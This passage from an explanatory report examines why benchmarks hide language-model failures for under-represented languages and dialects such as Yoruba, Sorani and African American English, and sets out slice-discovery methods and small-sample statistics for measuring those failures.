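Each adjustment follows the gradient of $L$, so a pattern's expected influence on the model is proportional to how often it occurs. Badhe and colleagues explain that adjustments for common patterns can also overwrite what the model has learned about a rare one. The model can then reduce its average error by giving a generic continuation instead of the correct rare one. In their example, a model assumes that a person born in 18th-century France was a peasant because it knows nothing about the individual. For the same reason, a model that has seen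 few examples of the AAE "He be working" could treat it as the much more common "He is working".

A model may fail to produce a rare fact that it has learned. Many systems choose each token at random from only the most probable candidates, which can exclude the correct word if it is rare.

Text in languages that are rare in training data also splits into more tokens. The tokenizer, the software that splits text, gives common strings their own tokens and breaks uncommon words into fragments. On Wikipedia text, Penedo and colleagues found that Llama 3's tokenizer used an average of 1.4 tokens per word for English, 2.1 for Swahili, 2.7 for Hindi and 10.1 for Telugu, a language of southern India. Telugu words tend to be long, but most of the difference comes from Llama 3's vocabulary, since the tokenizer of another model, Bloom, needed only 2.1 tokens per Telugu word. Fragmentation makes words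 harder for models to learn, raises users' bills where companies charge by the token, and reduces how much text a model can process at once.

Developers can train tokenizers that split text in under-represented languages into fewer tokens. For *Tiny Aya* (2026), a small model from the company Cohere, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues trained a tokenizer on a mixture that gave extra weight to under-represented language families and scripts. On text in Telugu, Khmer and the Ge'ez script of Amharic, among others, it used fewer tokens per character than three comparable tokenizers.

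A lack of training text about a place causes errors even when the user writes in standard English. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which models accurately ranked American holidays by popularity but did much worse on holidays in regions with less online text, such as Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. A Kenyan who asks about local customs in perfect English can therefore get a worse answer than an American who asks about American customs.

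### Corpus size and scores

If sparse text causes these errors, languages with more text should score higher. Azime and colleagues compared the amount of FineWeb2 text in 14 African languages with GPT-4o's scores in those languages, relative to its English scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation. Swahili had the most text and the highest scores, while Wolof was near the bottom on both. These estimates are imprecise because they cover only 14 languages, with a rough 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.88 for the translation figure. Azime and colleagues also urge caution.

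Even a precise correlation would not show that the amount of text causes the scores, because other factors vary with that amount. Amharic does well in topic classification but poorly in translation, which Azime and colleagues tentatively attribute to how tokenizers handle its script. They blame Yoruba's low translation scores on known faults in FLORES, so the test may understate how well models translate Yoruba. Language family also matters. Zulu and Xhosa are close relatives, so a model can apply much of what it learns from one to the other, while Wolof has no close relative with much text online.

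The amount of training text in each language is uncertain. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so FineWeb2 is a stand-in, and its count for each language depends on how much text the language identifier recognised as that language.

Researchers could directly test whether the amount of training text in a language affects performance by training two models that differ only in that amount. Penedo and colleagues ran controlled comparisons of this kind for their filters, and their Swahili model improved when they removed almost two thirds of the supposed Swahili documents. The amount of usable text probably affects performance, but the raw size of a collection is a crude measure of how much usable text it contains. Evaluators can still use raw size to decide which languages to check first.

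### Why the same shortage hides the errors

The training error $L$ and a benchmark's aggregate score are both weighted by frequency, so a group with little training text has little influence on what the model learns, and a group with few test items has little influence on the score. When the training data and the benchmark draw on the same web, these are largely the same groups.

Developers use benchmark scores to decide what to train on. Penedo and colleagues chose their filters by training models on differently filtered text and comparing the results in nine languages. They could not do this for every language, partly because many had no suitable tests. If a filter damages the text in an untested language, developers see no drop in scores and have no reason to change the filter. Deas and colleagues similarly argue that developers have no incentive to keep African American English in the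 training text when benchmarks are unlikely to contain it.

A community can still measure these errors long before anyone has enough text to fix them, because testing a model takes far less text than training one. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, but a few hundred well-chosen questions can reveal a large gap in performance.

Training data and tests can leave out dialect speakers even in the best-covered languages. The English questions in MMLU, for example, leave out speakers of African American English. Developers' tools also often don't account for regional differences. Salamanca and colleagues note that most of the data and software they used does not distinguish Brazilian from European Portuguese.

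Better labels would help only up to a point, because even native speakers disagree about where one variety ends and another begins. When volunteers for Ortiz Suarez and colleagues labeled the same line differently, more than half of the disagreements were between two kinds of Arabic. Evaluators therefore can't rely on labels to find test items for a dialect in a large collection.

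## Finding the groups on which a model fails

A slice is a group of items that an evaluator selects from an existing test, for example by language, region, dialect or topic. Slicing by label is easy, but it reveals failures only in groups that somebody thought to label.

### Labels and their intersections

Some failures affect only a combination of labels, such as legal questions in one dialect. To find them, the evaluator has to check each combination, or cell, and the number of cells grows quickly as more kinds of label are added. If a test has 2,000 English questions spread evenly over 10 dialects, 5 topics, 4 age groups and 2 ways of entering text (typing and dictation), it has 400 cells with only 5 questions in each.

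| Labels crossed | Cells | Items per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 10 | 200 |
| Dialect and topic | 50 | 40 |
| Dialect, topic and age | 200 | 10 |
| All four | 400 | 5 |

If label $k$ has $m_k$ values, crossing $K$ labels gives $m_1 m_2 \cdots m_K$ cells, so a test of $n$ items has an average of $n/(m_1 m_2 \cdots m_K)$ items per cell. In a cell of 5 items, one wrong answer lowers the score by 20 points. Items in real tests are spread unevenly across cells, so many cells would be empty.

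Combining only two labels at a time keeps the groups larger. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 descriptions of imaginary Indian people with six attributes, including caste, religion and gender identity, and had language models answer questionnaires about them. They then tested the 738 pairs of attribute values that at least 50 of these people shared.

Many audits report an intersectional failure whenever a model does worse on a combination of two labels than on either label alone. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of all questions, 80% of those in one dialect and 75% of those about law. If the two difficulties simply add up, it will correctly answer 65% of legal questions in that dialect. These audits would report an intersectional failure, even though the 65% can be predicted from the separate scores. A score of 45% would be evidence of an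 interaction, meaning an extra difficulty that arises only when the two occur together.

Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets that contained no interactions to measure how often the usual criterion detects interactions that aren't there. It flagged an average of 66.1 cells per dataset. Their test, which compares each cell with the sum of the separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09. Their test also found 84% of the interactions that they planted, compared with 32% for the usual criterion with a corrected significance test. It was less reliable on answers rounded to a questionnaire scale, where it raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets.

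An evaluator should also report the 65%, because bad legal advice is just as bad for a dialect speaker when the effects of dialect and topic only add up as when they interact. Whether the effects interact matters more for planning. If they only add up, an evaluator can use the scores for each label to estimate results for cells that are too small to measure, but if they interact, those cells have to be tested directly. Rahul and colleagues had too little data in their main sample to detect an interaction between caste and class, but they found one in 12 of 13 open models after creating versions of the same person that differed only in those attributes.

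### Hidden stratification

The term for the problem of unlabelled groups, "hidden stratification", comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) used it for data that contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may perform differently. For instance, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look quite different on a scan.

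In their best-known example, they examined a model that detected collapsed lungs and other conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether the patient had a drain.

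The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random X-ray with the condition as more suspicious than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Drains were present in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, not on the untreated patients whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

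Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such subsets. Experts can list and label the subsets in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can also look for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare group that supplies only a few errors. The third way is to cluster the cases with an algorithm and compare the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, a simple clustering algorithm produced one cluster with many errors, in which 17% of cases had drains, and another with few errors, in which 84% did. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it failed to separate the subsets the researchers already knew about.

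This work is seven years old and concerns image classifiers, but language benchmarks have the same structure. The label "English" covers AAE speakers, people writing in their second language and people dictating to a phone, and few benchmarks record which of these groups an example comes from. The problem is also unsolved in medical imaging, where *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the metadata developers have.

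### Automatic slice discovery

Later algorithms automated more of the search. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) designed an influential early one, Domino, for images and medical recordings.

Domino first uses a model such as CLIP to convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, so it can place a picture and a phrase in the same space.

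It then clusters the items by content and by error. Let $z$ be an item's embedding, $y$ its correct label and $\hat y$ the model's prediction. Domino assumes that each item belongs to one of several slices $j$, each with its own typical content, labels and predictions, and finds the slices that make the data most probable under

$$\sum_j P(j)\,P(z \mid j)\,\big[P(y \mid j)\,P(\hat y \mid j)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

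The higher the setting $\gamma$, the more weight the algorithm puts on grouping items with the same kind of mistake, such as photographs of empty sky that the model labels as containing birds. When $\gamma$ is zero, the algorithm groups items by content alone.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its items, subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. A person can then judge whether a phrase such as "empty sky" plausibly explains the model's errors. Finally, they can collect or set aside other items that fit the description and check whether the model does badly on those too.

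Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and at least one known failing slice. Domino found only 36% of the slices, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found. The researchers warn that such tools can give users a false sense of security, and ask whether embeddings learned from the web make under-represented groups harder to find. Newer algorithms do better on some tests. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which clusters only the items that the model got wrong, recovered known error groups more accurately than competing methods, but it works only with models that predict through a layer of named concepts.

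No clustering algorithm can separate items that the embedding places together. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that neural networks learn to ignore variation that is irrelevant to their task. The ignored variation may be what causes the errors. This is a particular worry for dialects, because an embedding that places sentences with the same meaning together should put the AAE and Standard English versions of a maths problem side by side. The clusters would then group problems by subject rather than dialect, as HARMONY's might.

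A person can steer the search towards groups that matter. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose errors that might share a cause, and an annotator judged whether they belonged together. In tests on toxic-comment detection, the best versions identified several slices with competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the available labels. The researchers already knew those slices, so the test is weak evidence that the method can find groups nobody has defined.

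### Searching by the model's own concepts

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer et al., 2025) searches for slices inside the language model. The method looks for "model gaps", concepts on which the model performs badly, and "benchmark gaps", concepts that the benchmark barely tests.

One method for finding the groups on which a model fails uses a benchmark, the model's score on each item, and a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that represents a language model's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. Another language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

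Let $s_{ci}$ be the average activation of concept $c$ per token in item $i$, and let $m_i$ be the model's score on that item, from 0 to 1. With $K$ concepts in total, the coverage of a concept in one benchmark and the model's performance on it are

$$\text{coverage}_c = \frac{\sum_i s_{ci}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_i s_{c'i}}, \qquad \text{performance}_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,s_{ci}}{\sum_i s_{ci}} .$$

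A coverage of 1 means the concept is as active as the average concept in that benchmark. Performance is the model's average score, with each item weighted by how active the concept is on it. Suppose a concept has activations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 on three items, and the model fails the first and passes the others. Its ordinary accuracy is 67%, but its performance on the concept is 20%. The method averages coverage and performance across benchmarks, giving each benchmark equal weight.

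Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five small open models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing from all ten benchmarks they examined. Several of these concerned regulation or an assistant explaining its own limits. The model performed worst on concepts such as politely declining a request. In a separate analysis of MMLU, the method suggested that some history topics were missing. A keyword search and manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions about the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis. Translating the same questions into 42 languages would not add these topics.

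The evidence for the model gaps is weaker. The scores barely changed when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the items, but stable scores can still be misleading. The researchers also report that the method recovered 42 of the 43 weaknesses in Llama that an existing tool, AutoDetect, had found. But the method flagged 115 of AutoDetect's 116 categories as gaps, so it would have matched nearly any list of weaknesses drawn from them.

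Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had scored badly on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names". To investigate, the researchers gave it a logic problem about two people 10 times without names and 10 times with the people named Omar and Mahmoud. It answered correctly 8 times without the names and 3 times with them. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The experiment also didn't test common English names, so having any names at all might have caused the drop. A larger test with several problems and several kinds of name would be easy to run and would settle the question.

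The method has two limits that matter for under-represented groups. It does not correct for question difficulty, so a concept can score badly because it tends to appear in difficult questions. It also cannot detect a concept that the model does not represent internally. A model trained on too little AAE to represent the habitual *be* would have no feature for it, so the method would not reveal the gap.

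### Failures that appear by chance

Searching through hundreds of slices produces even more false alarms than comparing 42 languages. Suppose a model gets 20% of items wrong in every group, and an evaluator examines 300 slices of 50 items each. The slices will average 10 errors, but by chance alone about nine of them will have 16 or more, an error rate of at least 32%. The worst will typically have about 19, or 38%. An evaluator who sees only that slice and its plausible label would conclude that the model fails there almost twice as often as elsewhere.

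The remedy is to check the suspicious slices on items that were not used to choose them. With 50 new items each, the nine slices flagged by chance will average about 10 errors, and most likely none will reach 16. A slice with a true error rate of 40% would reach 16 about nine times in ten.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, documented the effect with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents. They compared error rates for questions with and without each of 34 properties, such as long question text. In the portion of the data they searched, 20 properties showed a difference of at least 10 points. They then shuffled the property labels at random among the questions to see what differences chance could produce. Only one property had a larger difference than 95% of the shuffled versions, and that difference shrank from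 36 points to 5 on the held-out questions.

Their full procedure, JANUS, combines decoys with a held-out check, but it still confirms false patterns and misses real ones. When Repantis and colleagues removed all real patterns from the LongBench data by shuffling the errors, JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of trials. A standard correction for multiple tests, with the same held-out check, did so in 1.4%, which makes it the better choice here. In simulations with samples of about this size, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. Its detection rate reached 80% only for differences of roughly 36 to 47 points. Therefore, if a search of about a hundred questions confirms nothing, that is almost no evidence against a moderate dialect gap.

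Holding items back also makes small groups smaller. If a benchmark has 12 Yoruba items, splitting them in half leaves 6 for the search and 6 for the check. It is usually better to use all 12 for the search and write new questions for the check.

### Groups that a search cannot find

Like HARMONY, these searches cannot reveal failures on a group that has no items. If the group does have items, they may not be labelled, and an evaluator may try to infer the labels from the text. This is unreliable for AAE, as the false matches that Deas and colleagues found in C4 show. Such errors also shrink the measured gap. Suppose 2% of messages are in AAE, and a classifier flags 90% of them but also 5% of the other messages. Only 27% of the flagged messages will be in AAE. If the model's accuracy is 20 points lower on AAE, the flagged messages will show a gap of only about 5 points.

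Inferring ethnicity from dialect adds another source of error. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion-detection software, cautions that not all Black people use AAVE and not everyone who uses it is Black. Another objection is ethical, because users who ask a chatbot for help haven't agreed to have a company guess their ethnicity, and the stored guesses could harm them if they leaked or if someone used them for another purpose. Asking volunteers to describe their own language avoids most of these problems, though volunteers may differ from other users.

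### Testing led by communities

Evaluators can also ask people from the group to lead the testing. Community members can supply questions that no dataset contains, and they notice faults that an outsider would miss. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a project on health chatbots in India in which civil society organisations and users help decide what to test and how to score the answers. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collects users' goals and judgements of success alongside their conversations with a model. Its pilot produced findings that the transcripts alone could not have. This helps detect silent failures, because a fluent but useless answer can look fine in a transcript.

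In Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, eight linguists made 655 evaluations of chatbot answers in English, Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish, on matters such as legal processes, school enrolment and digital surveillance. They rated accuracy, tone and whether the answer was specific enough to act on. For every model and situation they measured, answers were worse in the other languages than in English. The gaps in accuracy, tone and empathy were largest for Pashto and Sorani, a variety of Kurdish. The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the linguists could see which language they were rating, and ratings of empathy depend on the rater. But a multiple-choice exam in the same languages would not have measured whether a family could use the answer to enrol a child in school.

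*DisaBench* (2026) took a similar approach with disabled people, who helped define twelve categories of harm. On 175 prompts given to three models, the rate of harmful answers was nearly three times as high for prompts about vision as for those about neurodivergence and learning disabilities. General-purpose evaluations tended to miss harms such as pity, which people with experience of disability recognised. How harmful a term was also varied between communities and over time, so *DisaBench* concludes that other languages need their own version of the test, developed with local communities, rather than a translation.

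Having a language model play the part of community members works worst for the groups that most need it, though it would be cheaper than asking the members themselves. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) had an open model from OpenAI predict how different groups of Americans would rate conversations. The model's error rose steadily as the groups became more specific, and generally rose as they became less common.

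*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that the make-up of a testing team determines which risks it prioritizes. Eight linguists cannot represent every Pashto speaker, and testers looking for failures will find them more often than ordinary users do. Their reports are good evidence that a failure exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is. If the linguists noticed that answers in Sorani often left out a step in enrolling a child, an evaluator could estimate how often this happens by writing a few dozen new enrolment questions in Sorani and counting the answers that omit the step.

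## Measuring accuracy for small groups

Suppose an evaluator writes 50 questions in Sorani about enrolling a child in school, and a chatbot answers 40 of them correctly. Its measured accuracy is 80%, but a different 50 questions would probably have given a different figure. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The standard error in this example is 5.7 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so here it is 80% plus or minus about 11 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

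The formula fails when a small group scores close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 12 of a benchmark's Yoruba items right, $p(1-p)$ is zero and the interval has no width. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free software library for analysing benchmark results, includes two better intervals for right-or-wrong scores. One of them, the Wilson interval, runs from 76% to 100% for the Yoruba items.

Comparing two groups takes many more items than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain and the difference between them is usually small. If the groups' true accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each group answers its own separate questions, the number of items needed in each group is

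$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} .$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). To detect a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75%, an evaluator needs about 1,090 items per group. If one group has many thousands of items, the other still needs about 590.

With only 50 items in each group, the chance of detecting a 5-point drop in accuracy is about 9%. The gap would have to be about 25 points for that chance to reach 80%. An evaluator who tests 50 questions per dialect and reports "no significant difference" has therefore learned almost nothing about whether a 5-point gap exists.

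These formulas also assume that the items are independent, which translations of the same question are not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined MGSM, a school maths test with 250 questions in ten versions each. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for the overall score. Treating each question and its translations as one cluster gave 1.62 points, so the 2,500 items were only as informative as about 700 independent ones.

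The same problem arises when a few people write all of a group's questions, or when many questions concern the same passage. Evaluators often overlook this problem and other sources of noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing, who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

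### When a test finds no failures

A model with a failure rate of $q$ passes $n$ independent items in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $q$ gives roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. An evaluator who sees no failures in $n$ items can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

Fifty correct answers in Sorani therefore rule out only failure rates above about 6%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 different questions with no failures. Asking 50 questions six times each is not a substitute, because a model that gets a question right once will probably get it right again.

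Measuring an extremely low failure rate by random sampling takes even more answers. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a standard error of 1 in a million would take 10 million answers. They looked for a method that needs fewer, using school maths problems with slots for names and numbers. A program filled the slots to produce about 100,000 versions of each problem.

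The researchers found that failures often clustered on particular values. In a problem about juggling, one slot gave the fraction of golf balls that were blue. In about 82% of the failures by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, that fraction was 2/7. The researchers' method samples all values equally at first, then in the next round samples more often those that appeared in failures.

After ten rounds, the sample contains a much larger share of difficult versions than the original set, so the method gives failures on those versions a smaller weight. If a version makes up a share $P$ of the original set and a share $Q$ of the new sample, a failure on it counts as $P/Q$ of a failure. Suppose 1% of the original problems use the fraction 2/7, and the evaluator raises their share to 50%. Each failure on these problems counts as 0.02 of a failure, so the estimate still describes the original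 set.

For an equally precise estimate, the method needed fewer than half as many answers as random sampling in most cases, and 1/156 as many in the best case. It saved almost nothing on a problem that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 2.6% of the time, where the failures were spread more evenly. All the savings were measured in experiments on three small models that took a majority vote over several answers to each problem, which removes much of the random error.

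An evaluator could make dialect one of the slots and use the same method to look for dialects on which a model fails, but the search would cover only the dialects listed for that slot.

Faulty answer keys limit what any such test can measure. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) warns that evaluators tend to attribute the few remaining errors on an older benchmark to mistakes in its answer key, when some may be genuine failures. If a model truly fails one item in 1,000, and one answer in 1,000 on the key is wrong, the measured failure rate will be about twice the true one.

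### Dividing the items between groups

An evaluator who can afford only a fixed number of items has to decide how many to give each group. Under proportional allocation, each group receives its share $w_g$ of the target population. Equal allocation ignores those shares. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more items to groups that are larger or whose results vary more:

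$$n_g \propto w_g\,\sigma_g .$$

For pass-or-fail items, $\sigma_g=\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}$, which is greatest when the model gets half of the items right.

For example, suppose 90% of a bank's customers write in English, 9% in Swahili and 1% in Yoruba, and a model's true accuracy is 90% in English, 80% in Swahili and 50% in Yoruba. The evaluator can test the model on at most 1,000 items.

| Allocation | English items | Swahili items | Yoruba items | SE of aggregate (points) | SE for Yoruba (points) |
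|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.99 | 15.8 |
| Neyman | 868 | 116 | 16 | 0.98 | 12.5 |
| At least 200 each | 600 | 200 | 200 | 1.13 | 3.5 |
| Equal | 334 | 333 | 333 | 1.49 | 2.7 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise aggregate score, but it assigns Yoruba only 16 items because Yoruba has so little weight in the aggregate. The Yoruba score then has a margin of error of about ±25 points, which makes it almost useless. Setting a minimum of 200 items per language makes the Yoruba score far more precise and increases the standard error of the aggregate by only 0.15 points.

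When the allocation is not proportional, the evaluator has to weight each group's score by $w_g$ to calculate the aggregate. In this example, the weighted aggregate is 88.7%, while a simple average of all items under equal allocation would be about 73%.

The number of test items needed to measure accuracy for a group barely depends on the group's size. A 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points requires at most about 385 items, whether the language is Yoruba or English. An evaluator who needs a usable score for every group should therefore first give each group the minimum number of items it needs, then divide the remaining items among the groups.

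### Why parallel tests need fewer items

In a parallel test, the model answers the same questions in both varieties, so differences in difficulty between two sets of questions cannot cause the gap. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in Standard American English and AAE, with these results:

| | AAE version right | AAE version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version right | 150 | 20 |
| Standard version wrong | 6 | 24 |

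The model gets 85% right in Standard English and 78% in AAE. If these scores came from two separate sets of 200 questions, the 7-point gap would have a standard error of 3.9 points and would not be statistically significant ($p = 0.07$).

McNemar's test uses only the 26 questions on which the results differ. If the dialect made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The actual split was $b = 20$ to $c = 6$. The test statistic is

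$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{13^2}{26}=6.5 ,$$

which gives $p = 0.011$. The standard error of the gap falls to 2.5 points. With fewer than 25 differing results, the software from Chandrahas calculates the coin-toss probability exactly, because the approximation becomes unreliable.

The saving depends on how often the two results differ. If they differ on a share $d$ of the questions, detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes about

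$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-0.05^2)}{0.05^2}$$

questions. That is about 310 when $d$ is 10% and 460 when it is 15%, compared with 1,090 per group for separate tests. If the model's results on the two versions were unrelated, $d$ would be 35% for accuracies of 80% and 75%, and the parallel test would need about 1,090 questions as well.

Some results differ only because the model answers the same question differently on different attempts. Averaging several attempts reduces this noise. In a worked example by Miller, two models answer the same 198 questions, and the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 13.2 points. With ten answers to each question, it falls to 7.5 points. Even with unlimited answers it would be about 6.6 points, so detecting a smaller difference requires more questions.

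### Testing many groups at once

An evaluator who compares five dialects with the standard variety has five chances of a false alarm. The Holm correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or below. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

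Suppose the AAE result above is one of five, and the p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.40. The first two are below their thresholds of 0.010 and 0.0125. The third exceeds its threshold of 0.0167, so the evaluator stops there and reports gaps for two dialects. Without the correction, four of the five would have counted as significant.

The correction makes real gaps harder to find. With 42 languages, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0012, and detecting a gap at that threshold takes about twice as many questions as at 0.05. When missing a failing group would be worse than raising a false alarm, the evaluator can use a looser threshold and then test the groups it flags on new questions.

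Even a large benchmark may not show which of two models is more accurate. Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models from 2024, each tested on 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, including a 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The developers had published only overall scores, so he had to treat each model's results as a separate sample. With results for each question, he could have used a more sensitive paired test, which might have confirmed some of those gaps. A paired test of the gap between two languages is likewise impossible when developers publish only one score for each.

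### Partial pooling

Official statisticians sometimes withhold noisy scores for small groups. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US school exam, publishes no average for a group with fewer than 62 sampled students. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) reports that in some years this rule has left results for American Indian and Alaska Native students unpublished in more than 40 states.

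Partial pooling is an alternative that combines a small group's own score with the average over all groups:

$$\hat a_g = L\,\bar a_g+(1-L)\,\bar a,\qquad L=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n} .$$

Here $\bar a_g$ is the group's measured accuracy, $\bar a$ is the overall mean, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the results within the group, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies. $L$, the weight on the group's own data, approaches 1 when the group has many items or the groups differ widely, and 0 when the group has few items and the groups are similar.

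Pooling makes sense when the groups are alike. If 40 languages all have true accuracies between 80% and 90%, a score of 40% on 10 items in one more language is probably partly bad luck, and pooling will reduce the average error across the languages. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a related model, in which performance on other tasks helps stabilize the estimate for a task with few questions.

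However, pooling can also erase a real failure. Suppose the group has 10 items and a score of 40%, the overall mean is 85%, $\tau$ is 0.05 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.24. Then

$$L=\frac{0.0025}{0.0025+0.024}\approx 0.09,$$

and the pooled estimate is about 81%. Its 95% interval runs from about 71% to 90%, which does not even overlap with the interval of roughly 10% to 70% from the group's own data. A reader who saw only the pooled estimate would conclude that the model serves this group nearly as well as the others.

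The result depends heavily on $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.20$, the estimate would be 57%. Evaluators usually estimate $\tau$ from the groups they have measured well, mostly those with plenty of data. If models do similarly well on all of those groups, $\tau$ will be small, and the formula will treat a model's failure on a low-resource language as chance variation.

Yavuz and Kaplan tested pooling on simulated NAEP results, for which they knew every group's true average. They compared a standard method, which assumes that differences between student groups are the same in every state, with a more flexible one that estimates from the data how much those differences vary. They ran both methods on ten states with similar results and ten with dissimilar results.

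For groups averaging three or fewer sampled students, the standard method was much more accurate than the flexible one. Its average error on the exam's 500-point scale was 6.8 points in the similar states and 8.5 in the dissimilar ones, compared with 19.3 and 22.3 for the flexible method. But the simulation had placed those groups' true averages near the overall mean, so any estimate close to the mean would be fairly accurate. Yavuz and Kaplan say they would not expect the same result for groups that differ from the mean.

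In the dissimilar states, the flexible method did better for groups with more than 10 students. For Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in the sample, the standard method was off by an average of 18.6 points and the flexible method by 6.8. The standard method's 95% intervals contained the true average in only 2% of the simulations, compared with 95% for the flexible method. However, the flexible method was no more precise in these simulations than an ordinary average of the group's own results, so it did not reduce the number of students needed.

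Evaluators who use pooling should therefore publish each group's own score and number of questions next to the pooled estimate. They can also check whether the group's score is compatible with that estimate. If the true accuracy in the example were 81%, the model would get 4 or fewer of 10 questions right only about once in 200 tests. A result that unlikely is a good reason to write more questions for the group before trusting the pooled estimate.

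### Correcting automatic grades with human ones

When answers are open-ended, grading them is often the most expensive part of a test. A judge model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it may be systematically too generous or too harsh. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small sample of human grades to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it. If $f$ is the judge's grade and $y$ the human grade, the estimate is

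$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i) .$$

The first term is the judge's average score over $N$ answers that no human has graded. The second is the average difference between the human and judge scores on $n$ answers that both have graded.

Suppose a judge passes 84% of 2,000 answers in Swahili. On another 100 answers, chosen at random, it passes 85 and Swahili-speaking graders pass 75. Subtracting this 10-point difference from 84% gives an estimate of 74%. If the judge was too generous on 12 of the 100 answers and too harsh on 2, the standard error is about 3.7 points, compared with 4.3 for the human grades alone. Combining the judge with 100 human grades is then about as precise as using 137 human grades alone.

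The human graders have to check answers from the group in question, because a model judge's errors may differ between languages. If the judge marks wrong answers as correct more often in Swahili than in English, a correction measured in English would still leave the estimate of Swahili accuracy too high.

The number of human grades this saves depends on how well the judge predicts them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning a study. Let $n^*$ be the number of human grades that would be enough without a judge, and $\rho^2$ the share of the variation in human grades that the judge's grades predict. However many answers the judge grades, the study still needs at least

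$$n_{\min}=n^*(1-\rho^2)$$

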